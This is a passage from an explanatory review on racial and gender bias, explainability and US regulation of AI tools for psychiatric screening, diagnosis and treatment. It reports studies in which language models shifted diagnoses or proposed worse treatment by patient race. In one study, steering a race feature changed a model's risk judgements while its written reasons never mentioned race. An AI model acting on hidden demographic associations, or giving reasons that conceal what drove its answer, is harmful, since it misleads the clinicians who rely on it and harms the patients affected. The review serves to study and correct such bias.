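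With 200 depressed people in each group, the true gap in the example is probably between 21 and 39 points. With only 20 in each, it could be anywhere from 2 to 58 points.

The results of Junias and colleagues show why a clinic should not guess in advance which group a tool will fail. They fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa on DAIC-WOZ, and it detected 71% of depressed white participants, 46% of depressed African American participants and none of the three depressed Hispanic participants. When they gave the interviews to GPT-4o mini, with one labelled interview as an example, the average of sensitivity and specificity was highest for African American participants (0.84), followed by Hispanic (0.69) and white participants (0.66).

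Once a developer has found a gap, an explanation can suggest a cause. Suppose word attributions show that the tool in the example relies heavily on "my therapist" and the names of antidepressants. If people in the second group have had less access to treatment, fewer of them will mention either, and the tool will miss more of them. The developer can test this by deleting every mention of treatment from both groups' transcripts. If the first group's detection rate then falls to the second group's, those mentions account for the gap. If the gap stays the same, the cause must be something else, such as how people in the second group describe their symptoms.

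Without the group results, nobody would have had much reason to look, because it is sensible to suspect depression when someone mentions a therapist. Something similar may have happened in DAIC-WOZ. The models that Junias and colleagues tested read both the answers and Ellie's questions, including her follow-ups about past therapy, so differences in treatment history could have contributed to the gaps.

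Junias and colleagues read some of the errors to look for causes. They suspected that MentalRoBERTa had wrongly flagged one Hispanic participant because of informal or vague phrases such as "normal kid stuff" and "I don't even know". Rewording those phrases and running the model again would test this guess.

### Changing only the patient's identity

Another way to find bias is to give a model the same case several times and change only the patient's stated group. Any consistent change in the answer must come from the change of group, and the researcher doesn't need to know the right diagnosis. But a tool that ignored race completely would pass this test even if it missed depression more often in Black patients because it had learned how white people describe it.

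In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), Bouguettaya and colleagues gave ten psychiatric cases to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a smaller medical model. Each case had one version that did not indicate race, one that implied that the patient was African American and one that stated it. Two psychologists rated the 120 responses for bias. The diagnoses changed little, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was African American. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least. According to a news digest, *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*, the bias was greatest in the schizophrenia cases.

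The 120 responses are one per model for each version of each case. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so some of the differences between versions may have been unrelated to race. Including versions that only implied race was a good idea, because people who talk to a chatbot may never state theirs. MIT News' *Study reveals AI chatbots can detect race* reported in 2024 that chatbots could infer race from messages and responded with less empathy as a result.

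McCalla and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025 and early 2026. They wrote 1,152 short descriptions of people with eating problems, varying the person's gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence, and asked ten models for a single diagnosis for each. Half of the descriptions were clear cases of anorexia, and the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. The other half were ambiguous, and the models diagnosed depression in 24.8% of those with a white patient, 62% of those with a Black patient and 71% of those with a Latine patient.

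This may help explain why Bouguettaya and colleagues saw so little change in diagnoses. If their ten cases were fairly straightforward, the symptoms would have made the diagnosis clear, and race would have had little effect on it. Audits that use textbook cases could therefore underestimate bias in ordinary practice, where symptoms are often ambiguous at the first appointment.

The averages also hide a difference between men and women. White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 answers, whereas white men received one about half the time. Black men were less likely than white men to get a depression diagnosis, so the large average difference between Black and white patients comes entirely from the women. A rate of zero across ten models is surprising, so someone should check whether the published descriptions differ in anything besides the patient's identity.

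It is also unclear which patients got the better answer. McCalla and colleagues regard the ambiguous cases as mainly consistent with anorexia. But their printed example describes a teenager with a poor appetite, social withdrawal and flat emotions after a stressful event, who denies being preoccupied with food or weight. Many psychiatrists would consider depression first. The experiment is good evidence that identity can change a diagnosis, but not that the change always made it worse. Forcing the models to name one diagnosis may also have exaggerated the differences, since a single answer can't show that a model favoured depression only slightly.

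The ten models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer current. Some tests of newer models are more reassuring, but they come from outside psychiatry. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (June 2026) found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy on written cases, and small differences for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (May 2026), stating a patient's race changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's dental recommendations very slightly. Older results were also mixed. The 2025 review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* covers 11 studies of race, several of which found little or no bias.

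A biased model might still do better than clinicians, but few studies compare the two. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (2025) compared them on cases that varied the type of trauma instead of the patient's identity. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude always chose the right diagnosis. Llama often mistook obsessive compulsive disorder for post-traumatic stress disorder when the patient had experienced sexual trauma. For the obsessive compulsive disorder case, the models on average rated the right diagnosis higher than the professionals did.

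### A feature for Black identity

Changed-identity tests show that a model's answer depends on race, but they don't show how. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the associations responsible. They studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2, using autoencoders that other researchers had already trained, each with about 16,000 features.

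Researchers ran hospital discharge summaries of Black and white patients through two language models and trained a probe to predict each patient's race from the models' features. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature was one that responds to references to African Americans. That feature alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

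Ahsan and Wallace then read the passages that activated this feature most. Some were unsurprising, mentioning "African-American" or conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But the feature was also active on passages about cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. They had to read clinical text because labels based on general text could be badly wrong. For example, a feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements.

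To find out whether the feature affected the models' answers, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened it while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays. If $z_r$ is the feature's activation and $z_{\max}$ is the highest activation of any feature on that input, the new activation was

$$z_r' = z_r + \alpha z_{\max}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They asked each model to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and give its reasons. They repeated the experiment with a feature for white patients.

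| Model | Change in "yes" rate, Black feature | Change in "yes" rate, white feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | +0.51 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters | +0.80 | +0.09 |

An increase of 0.80 means 80 more "yes" answers per 100 patients, although the summaries had not changed. None of the written reasons mentioned race. In the printed example, the smaller model originally found no sign of risk. With the feature strengthened, it stated that the patient was African American and answered "yes", citing stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

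Like the doubled activations in the earlier patching experiment, these increases don't show how much race matters in ordinary use, because Ahsan and Wallace selected for a strong effect. They chose $\alpha$ on a separate set of summaries to get a high rate of "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. To measure more ordinary effects, they wrote the patient's race into the text. On the task with the largest gap, calling the patient Black instead of white multiplied the odds of "yes" over "no" by about 1.7. On the other four tasks, the odds changed by about a fifth or less, and not always to Black patients' disadvantage.

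### Comparing the corrections

The most direct remedy is better data and labels. McCalla and colleagues describe an algorithm that allocated extra care based on patients' past costs, and so gave Black patients lower priority than equally ill white patients. Once researchers had identified the problem, developers could greatly reduce it by choosing a better measure of need. Developers of a depression tool could similarly give everyone in the dataset the same diagnostic interview instead of relying on clinicians' existing diagnoses. More data from underrepresented groups may help too. Rai said in Penn Medicine's *Depression in Black people unnoticed by AI analyzing social media* that their models might have lacked such data, though their results suggest that a little more of the same kind would not be enough.

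Developers can also retrain a model to treat groups more equally. Junias and colleagues tried two methods on MentalRoBERTa. The first trains the model to reduce its error on whichever group it currently serves worst:

$$L = \max_{s} L_s$$

where $L_s$ is the model's average error on group $s$. The other minimises the usual error plus a penalty for the largest gap between any two groups:

$$L = L_{\text{base}} + \lambda \max_{i,j} |L_i - L_j|$$

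The table gives sensitivity and then specificity, which follows from the published averages of the two.

| Training | White | African American | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71%, 80% | 46%, 96% | 0%, 100% |
| Worst group | 63%, 67% | 74%, 71% | 88%, 69% |
| Gap penalty | 98%, 16% | 98%, 15% | 100%, 16% |

Training on the worst group greatly improved detection for African American and Hispanic participants, but made it somewhat worse for white participants and raised more false alarms for everyone else. The model trained with the gap penalty achieved almost perfect equality by flagging nearly everybody, including about 85% of the people who were not depressed. This nearly useless model got the best fairness score of the three because Junias and colleagues' score compares only sensitivities.

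A clinic that cannot retrain the model could set a different threshold for each group. In the earlier example, it would lower the threshold for the second group until the tool detected 160 of that group's 200 depressed members. Junias and colleagues cite research on data in tables, such as health records, where adjusting thresholds made predictions fairer without making them much worse. But the clinic would have to know each patient's group and decide which threshold to use for patients who belong to several. Lowering the threshold also adds false alarms, especially when the scores contain little information. With a correlation of only 0.13, as for Rai and colleagues' Black participants, a lower threshold would flag many more people almost at random.

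The easiest correction is to tell the model to be fair. Junias and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to treat people equally and avoid stereotypes. When they gave it one example interview, the gap in sensitivity between women and men was 7 points without the instruction and 3 points with it. But giving it three examples without the instruction reduced the gap to 2 points, and neither approach consistently reduced differences by race.

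Ahsan and Wallace compared giving the models an instruction with removing the feature for Black identity by setting its activation to zero. They began with a simple task, asking the models to invent patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | No correction | Instruction | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
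| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Removal worked better for all three conditions. The researchers then tried more realistic tasks, such as judging whether a patient's history suggested a risk of cocaine abuse or whether someone needed pain medication. Removing all the race-related features (seven in one model and nine in the other) made no difference to the racial gap in three of five tests and reduced it only slightly in the other two. The instruction reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

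Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks, information about race may be spread over many features and mixed with clinical information. If so, removing a few features leaves most of the information about race in place. The results come from two small models and one hospital's records, so other models may respond differently. For now, the results support using sparse autoencoders to find associations that do not appear in a model's written reasons, but not relying on them to remove the bias.

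### Why deleting every trace of group can do harm

Removing all information about race and gender from a model can also remove facts that matter clinically. A tool cannot take postnatal depression into account without the information that a patient gave birth six weeks ago, and deleting every mention of race may obscure what a patient means when he says that racism at work is making him ill. Some signs of illness are also hard to separate from signs of race or gender. The feature that Ahsan and Wallace removed was active on cocaine use, which a psychiatrist would certainly want a tool to take into account.

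Rai and colleagues' results provide another reason. If frequent use of "I" is a sign of depression in one group but not in another, a model with no information about group has to interpret it the same way for everyone, and would be less accurate for some people as a result. Ahsan and Wallace therefore want to remove the influence of race only where it is irrelevant to the task, rather than make a model give positive answers equally often for every race.

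### When fairness measures conflict

People who agree that a tool should be fair may disagree about what fairness requires. They might ask that it detect the same share of depressed people in each group, that it raise false alarms for the same share of people without depression in each group, or that its probabilities be calibrated in each group. When depression is more common in one group than in another, a tool that makes mistakes generally can't do all three.

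Suppose group A is the earlier clinic of 1,000 people, 10% of whom are depressed, and group B is another 1,000 people, 30% of whom are depressed. The tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 80% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 63% |

The detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both groups, but a flagged patient's probability of depression is not. If the tool shows clinicians a 50% chance of depression for every flagged patient, that figure is correct for the two groups combined (320 of 640) but wrong for each group. The developer could display 31% for group A and 63% for group B. But if the clinic followed up only patients with a probability above 50%, it would follow up nobody in group A, including the 80 depressed people the tool had detected.

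The developer might instead try to make flags equally reliable in both groups. If $q$ is the share of a group who are depressed and $P$ is the share of flags that are right, then

$$\text{false alarm rate} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{1-P}{P} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

If the tool had a sensitivity of 80% and 63% of its flags were correct in both groups, its false alarm rate would have to be about 5% in group A and 20% in group B. A person without depression would then be about four times as likely to get a false alarm in group B as in group A. The conflict disappears only if depression is equally common in both groups or the tool raises no false alarms.

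The choice of which measure to prioritize depends on what happens after the tool flags a patient. Unequal detection is probably the worse problem if a flag only leads to a conversation with a nurse, while unequal false alarms are probably worse if a flag could contribute to compulsory treatment. When clinicians see a probability and weigh it against other evidence, it needs to be calibrated for the patient they are assessing.

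These calculations also assume that the labels are right. Perhaps depression is as common in group A as in group B, but clinicians have diagnosed only a third of the people in group A who have it. Many of the tool's 180 false alarms in group A could then be depressed people whom clinicians missed, and retraining the tool to eliminate those alarms would teach it to miss them too. To find out, the clinic could interview a sample of the flagged people who have no diagnosis.

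## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Even a tool with corrected error rates will raise some wrong flags, and the clinician has to decide whether to act on each flag. An explanation is supposed to help her notice a mistake, for instance by showing that the score depended mainly on an old diagnosis. It should also help her combine the score with what she knows about the patient, by showing what the tool included and what it missed. It should help her justify her decision to the patient, a colleague or a tribunal as well. Kandala and colleagues argue that clinicians cannot take professional responsibility for a tool's diagnosis without knowing the reasoning behind it.

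Researchers can test claims about how explanations affect clinicians' decisions by showing clinicians right and wrong predictions, with and without explanations. But far more studies have asked clinicians what they think of explanations.

### Trust and warranted trust

Researchers in such studies often ask clinicians how much they trust the tool. High trust is desirable only if it is warranted, meaning that clinicians rely on the tool when it is right and not when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is called over-reliance.

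In the clinic from the earlier example, the tool flags 260 of 1,000 people, and 80 of those flags are right. Suppose a psychiatrist who sees no explanations accepts 60% of the flags, right or wrong. If an explanation merely reassures her, she accepts 90% of both kinds. A more useful explanation helps her tell right flags from wrong ones, and she accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones.

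| | Right flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted | All flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 108 | 156 |
| Reassuring explanation | 72 | 162 | 234 |
| Useful explanation | 72 | 36 | 108 |

She accepts fewer flags with the useful explanation than with no explanation. A questionnaire might record this as a loss of trust and the reassuring explanation as a success, even though the reassuring explanation led to 54 more mistakes.

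### Wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts had scored 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (a poor choice), 0.5 or 1 (the best choice), and each clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs they chose.

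Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios. Five had no recommendation, and the other 12 came with a recommended drug and a list of the top five options. The researchers made up the recommendations so that eight were correct and four were wrong. One of the wrong ones was venlafaxine for a patient whose heart disease made it a poor choice. The researchers also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so that clinicians would not form a view of one model's accuracy.

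Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had a placebo explanation, which was only that recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes. A third group listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation, and a fourth gave specialists' rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for people with insomnia. The clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation.

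| Explanation | Score with correct recommendation | Score with wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered clinicians' average score to 0.299, while correct ones raised it to 0.384, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Across all 12 scenarios, clinicians scored 0.356 with the recommendations, almost the same as without them.

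No explanation clearly protected clinicians from wrong advice. They scored lowest when the advice came with a list of features, the format most like word attributions, and significantly lower than they did unaided. The difference between their scores with the list (0.262) and with a bare recommendation (0.298) could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the list did more harm.

The clinicians also made the opposite mistake, and it cost them more. Someone who followed every recommendation blindly would have scored 0.667. Someone with perfectly warranted trust would have followed the eight correct recommendations and done as well as an unaided clinician on the other four, for an average of

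$$\frac{8 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.357}{12} \approx 0.79$$

Nearly all of the gap between 0.79 and 0.356 comes from clinicians ignoring good advice, and the explanations did not correct this either. The researchers chose the two-thirds accuracy rate themselves, so how much this matters in practice depends on the tool.

Some participants may not have been paying close attention. Jacobs and colleagues recruited them through social media and gave each a $20 gift card. A fifth described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning. This group chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, about as often as someone picking at random from 24 drugs, yet participants who were more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful. Careless answers would have made every effect in the study harder to detect, including any protection that explanations gave.

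Another limitation is that the recommendations were made up, so no explanation could expose a real model's error. If a faithful explanation had shown that a tool ignored the patient's heart disease, more clinicians might have rejected the venlafaxine.

### Trust is easier to raise than accuracy

Experiments in other branches of medicine have found mixed effects of explanations on clinicians' trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, searched the literature up to March 2023 and found ten studies that measured this. Trust rose in five, did not change in three, and rose or fell in two, depending on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one had only two participants. The tools analysed images or tables, so none of this evidence concerns explanations of text.

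Two of the studies in the review measured more than trust. In one, 223 doctors read chest X-rays with advice from an AI tool, and some also saw marks on the image showing what the advice referred to. The marks improved accuracy among emergency and internal medicine doctors but not among radiologists, and neither group became more confident. According to the study's title, the benefit came from correct advice, but warranted trust also requires rejecting wrong advice. In the other study, 41 practitioners were more willing to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations.

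Interviews by the same team suggest why. Some clinicians skipped explanations that were long, redundant or likely to delay them. Others read them for confirmation of what they already thought. The team proposed interfaces that show an alternative view or prompt the clinician to confirm a decision before it takes effect. These are partly meant to slow clinicians down, but a psychiatrist with 15 minutes per patient may not tolerate the delay for long.

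*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) separated the effect of explanations from the effect of the AI's advice. Clinicians first diagnosed skin images with the AI's prediction alone, then with explanations added, and their trust rose by about 17.5%. But their trust was much higher when they agreed with the prediction (7.55) than when they disagreed (4.80), and clinicians who trust a tool mainly when it agrees with them get little help with their own mistakes.

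Results for accuracy are better in medical imaging. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured effects on decisions. Of these, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four reported no significant change. In one of the 23, doctors' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when they had AI assistance that included explanations, though some or all of that gain may have come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. McCradden and colleagues pointed out that highlights on a scan are also easier to check than the reasons for a suicide-risk score.

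Training may help clinicians use explanations better. In their review of reviews on mental health AI, Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues found that explainability rarely made a tool's output something clinicians could act on unless they had also been trained.

### Showing how unsure a tool is

A tool can also show how uncertain its prediction is, which could help a clinician know when to be careful, although it does not explain the prediction. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, 2025) examines how five psychologists, more than half of the screening team at a Danish internet therapy clinic, used such a tool.

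The tool is a small neural network, not a language model. It uses questionnaire answers and a few personal details to predict which of four treatments suits the applicant: depression, panic disorder, social phobia or specific phobia treatment. It makes each prediction 100 times, randomly switching off 5% of the network each time. The screen shows the results for each treatment as a shape. Its position gives the probability and its width shows how much the 100 results varied, so a 70% prediction with results from 68% to 72% looks different from one with results from 40% to 95%. Below the shapes, the tool lists the factors that counted for and against the prediction.

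The psychologists often mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the shapes correctly. One said that if the shapes overlapped too much, the whole team should review the case. The list of reasons was also useful. In one invented case where the questionnaire totals were all low, several psychologists overlooked that the applicant had answered yes to having a phobia until the tool's output drew their attention to it. Here an explanation helped correct something the clinicians had missed, a use that gets much less discussion than correcting the tool.

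All five were reluctant to rely on a tool that ignored what applicants wrote in their own words. They said this text sometimes reverses the impression the scores give. One would have wanted a check for suicide risk before using the tool. They were most comfortable letting it send clear cases on to an interview, and one thought it would be wrong to let it turn anyone away.

A language model could read the missing text, but its uncertainty is harder to measure. Repeated runs measure only its consistency. Gemma, for example, was consistent but only moderately accurate in the Scottish study, so a narrow shape on the screen could make a model like this look more accurate than it is.

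Kelly's study is a good source of design ideas, but it did not measure whether the tool improved decisions. The participants had no figures on the tool's accuracy and judged it largely by whether it agreed with them. One of them saw the problem: "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". The melanoma experiment told clinicians how certain the AI was, but their average trust was almost the same for high-certainty predictions (6.95) as for low-certainty ones (6.96). This suggests that people may not act on a display of uncertainty even if they understand it.

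### Explanations that clinicians prefer

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to design explanations for CHiRPE, a tool that reads transcripts of a standard interview about 15 kinds of early psychotic symptoms, such as suspiciousness. It predicts whether a young person is at clinical high risk, a state that sometimes precedes psychosis. The dataset had 943 transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30, recorded at 24 sites in several countries. Research assistants had labelled 83.6% as high risk and the rest as healthy. These labels do not record who later became psychotic, so CHiRPE learns to reproduce an assessment rather than forecast the illness.

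A program first matches the interviewer's questions to the 15 symptoms and divides the transcript accordingly. The language model Mistral-7B then summarises each segment in the third person, and a BERT-type classifier labels each summary as high risk or healthy. The most common label becomes the result for the whole interview.

All versions were more than 90% accurate on people whose interviews were not used in training, but labelling everyone high risk would have been about 84% accurate. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative, and for one version they were 93% and 81%. At those rates, about 96% of flags would be correct in the study's mix of people, but only about 35% in a clinic where one person in ten is at high risk. Clinicians there would have many wrong flags to recognise. Performance could also drop at a new clinic, because Fong and colleagues separated training and test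 data by person, not by site.

CHiRPE explains its flags with SHAP scores for words, presented in five formats. Two of these, a bar chart of words and a text with coloured highlights, are standard. Fong and colleagues developed the other three with clinicians: a bar chart of symptoms, the sentence that contributed most to the flag, and a short narrative, written by another language model, that includes a quotation from the interview. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated the five formats and two variations on them for interpretability, on a scale of 1 to 5.

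| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Highlighted text | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with one narrative | 4.32 |

The raters disliked the two standard formats. The combination of chart and narrative was rated highest, but the top four ratings did not differ significantly, so a single-sentence explanation did about as well. Five experts also rated how well the formats fitted their clinical reasoning, with similar results. One person asked in the written comments whether the system had received the full transcript or only the summary, which none of the formats would have shown.

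These ratings measure preference. Fong and colleagues did not ask anyone to make a decision about a patient, so the study does not show whether the popular formats would help clinicians reject a wrong flag. The formats might instead make a wrong flag more convincing by giving a fluent account of the person's symptoms. The questionnaire also introduced CHiRPE as very exciting and more than 90% accurate, which may have raised the ratings.

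In an automatic check, 6.8% of the narratives' statements contradicted the source. The narratives can also mislead readers about how CHiRPE reached its result. In the printed example, the most influential sentence is about the person constantly dwelling on past problems. The narrative adds that the person feels intense, unexplained guilt at least once a week. This may be true and clinically useful, but it tells the reader more about the patient than about the model. Because the majority of segments decides the result, the model might have flagged this person even if the segment about guilt had looked healthy.

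Fong and colleagues plan to test CHiRPE at the 24 sites. They could find out whether the preferred formats are also the useful ones by giving clinicians a mixture of right and wrong predictions in each format and counting how many wrong ones the clinicians reject.

Such tests are rare across explainable AI. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%) tested explanations on people. The true share is probably higher, because they identified human studies by searching titles and abstracts for certain phrases, which can miss some. An earlier survey they cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found tests with users in one in five. Many of the 128 tests were weak. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, and many used students instead of the doctors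 or pilots who were supposed to benefit.

### When US law asks for a reviewable basis

American law gives developers a reason to offer explanations whether or not they improve decisions. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so falls outside the FDA's device rules, if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
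2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or discharge summaries.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's current guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), recommends that developers meet the fourth by stating the tool's purpose and inputs and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The description should let clinicians judge whether the data represent their own patients. Each output should also come with relevant facts about the patient and a note of anything missing. Most of this is transparency in the sense used here. The guidance adds that seeing how the logic applied to the particular patient will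 help, but it does not prescribe a method of explanation, and developers may meet the condition in other ways.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that ranks antidepressants and other options for treating depression using a database of clinical studies. It tells the clinician which facts from the patient's record it used, but it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. The FDA therefore counts it as a device, which brings it under the agency's oversight but doesn't ban it.

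Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The guidance distinguishes a program that predicts future heart problems from one that predicts them within the next 24 hours, which remains a device. By analogy, a tool that warned a ward of an imminent suicide attempt would almost certainly be a device, while one that estimated longer-term risk from a patient's notes might not be. The chance of avoiding the device rules has grown this year. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), the 2022 guidance required software to offer a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other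 conditions.

The fourth condition makes sense for a program that looks up a treatment guideline, since a doctor can open the guideline and check whether it fits her patient. It is harder to defend for a language model. The law assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely on it too much, but the clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment did worse with wrong advice than with no advice, even though they could read the stated reasons for it. The FDA's guidance warns of automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, but says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the basis. A developer could therefore avoid FDA review by supplying a plausible-looking basis without showing that it helps anyone catch errors.

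Limited access to training data may also make it difficult for language-model tools to qualify. *FDA loosens the reins*, from the law firm McDermott, advises developers to consider whether the training data are accessible enough for clinicians to complete an independent review. A company that builds its tool on another firm's closed model may be unable to describe those data at all.

A separate federal rule covers the software that holds patients' records. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services required certified record systems to show users how developers had trained and tested the predictive tools supplied with them. In December 2025, the department proposed removing this requirement, so clinics would be wise to ask for the information in their contracts.

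### The FDA and generative mental health devices

Tools that advise patients directly cannot use the exemption, because it covers only recommendations to professionals. The FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025. For that meeting, the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defined a digital mental health device by its purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a psychiatric condition. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said the meeting would not focus on widely available generative AI tools, a category that includes the chatbots most people use.

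*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page published by an app maker, found no generative product for a mental health condition among the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, FDA staff told the committee that new diagnostic devices of this kind may need De Novo classification, a route for devices without a close predecessor. Developers would probably have to test them clinically before authorisation and monitor them afterwards.

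Outside mental health, the FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a language model. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes the device, from UpDoc, as a conversational system built around a fixed protocol. This design resembles the division of labour that Ji and colleagues recommended.

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate generative devices in general. Its discussion paper is not guidance and changes no policy. According to Innolitics, the paper would base the amount of evidence required on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Developers would test the finished device in up to ten areas, including how well it performs in different groups, whether it stays consistent when someone rewords the input, and whether it expresses false confidence.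 None of the ten areas is explanation itself. The paper also suggests that companies could confidentially give the FDA details of a closed model's design and training data, which would help the agency but not the clinician.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that hundreds of comments had arrived by early November. The FDA has not yet said which proposals it will adopt. One proposal would require developers to examine automation bias when they test how well a device communicates. To do that properly, developers would have to show users some wrong outputs and count how many the users accepted.

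## What patients need to understand and be able to contest

Clinicians can see a tool's output and reject it, but a patient may never learn that a tool was involved, even when its mistake causes a crisis team to be sent to their home. A patient's "right to an explanation" combines several claims: to know that a tool is in use, to consent to it, to understand a result about themselves, to correct wrong data, and to contest a decision. A clinic can meet most of these without explaining how the model works.

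### One flag and five claims

Suppose a 26-year-old cook uses a chatbot that his mental health clinic offers between appointments. One evening he types, "I'm done, I can't face another day of this", meaning his job in a hotel kitchen. A language model processes the message together with his record, which lists a 2021 overdose that was his brother's and was entered in the wrong file. The tool gives the cook a risk score of 72 out of 100 and flags him because the score is above 50. The duty nurse sees the flag and calls the crisis team, which sends two people he doesn't know to his door at ten that night.

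| Claim | What the cook needs |
|---|---|
| To know | A notice, before he types anything, that software checks his messages for suicide risk, and an honest answer afterwards about why the team came |
| To consent | The tool's purpose, what it reads, who sees a flag and what they may do, and a way to refuse without losing his appointments |
| To understand the result | What a score of 72 means, which information raised it and what the nurse made of it |
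| To correct data | Access to his record and to anything the tool has added to it |
| To contest the decision | The nurse's reasons, and somebody with the authority to withdraw the flag |

The clinic should ask him about the tool when he signs up, because a crisis team that believes someone is about to die will not wait for permission, and few people would want it to. McCradden and colleagues' view that consent does not require explaining the model fits his case well, since learning about activations would not help him decide whether to use the chatbot. It might help him to know that a message could lead to a home visit.

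A patient given a suicide-risk score of 72 could easily take it to mean a 72% chance that he will kill himself. Most suicide flags are wrong, so the clinic should tell him roughly how often its flags are right, which it can learn by testing the tool. Finding out what raised his score requires an explanation of his individual result. The clinic can get a useful one by removing part of his record and rerunning the tool. If deleting an overdose recorded by mistake lowers his score from 72 to 41, below the threshold for a flag, he was flagged because of the mistake.

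The correction also has to reach any copies. If the chatbot has written "history of overdose" in its own summary of the cook, the tool may keep reading that summary after the clinic corrects the original entry.

Even if the data had been correct and the overdose had been his own, he could still argue that the nurse should have phoned him before sending anyone. That complaint would be about her judgement and the clinic's procedures, so the model's internal workings would be irrelevant to it.

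The model's workings matter more if a patient suspects discrimination. If he thinks the tool gives higher scores to people who write in his dialect, he cannot tell from his own file whether he is right. Someone would have to compare the tool's errors across many patients, and might need to examine its activations to find the cause. An auditor can do this for him if he has somewhere to report his suspicion.

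### Why distress might call for a higher standard

*The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) argues that people in severe distress need a higher standard of interpretability than other chatbot users. It bases this on clinical research into how distress affects thinking. Distressed people tend to see more threats around them, interpret neutral information as negative or as being about themselves, and jump to conclusions. They also find new information harder to process, yet may more readily accept it as fact and treat it as an instruction, especially if it seems to come from an authority.

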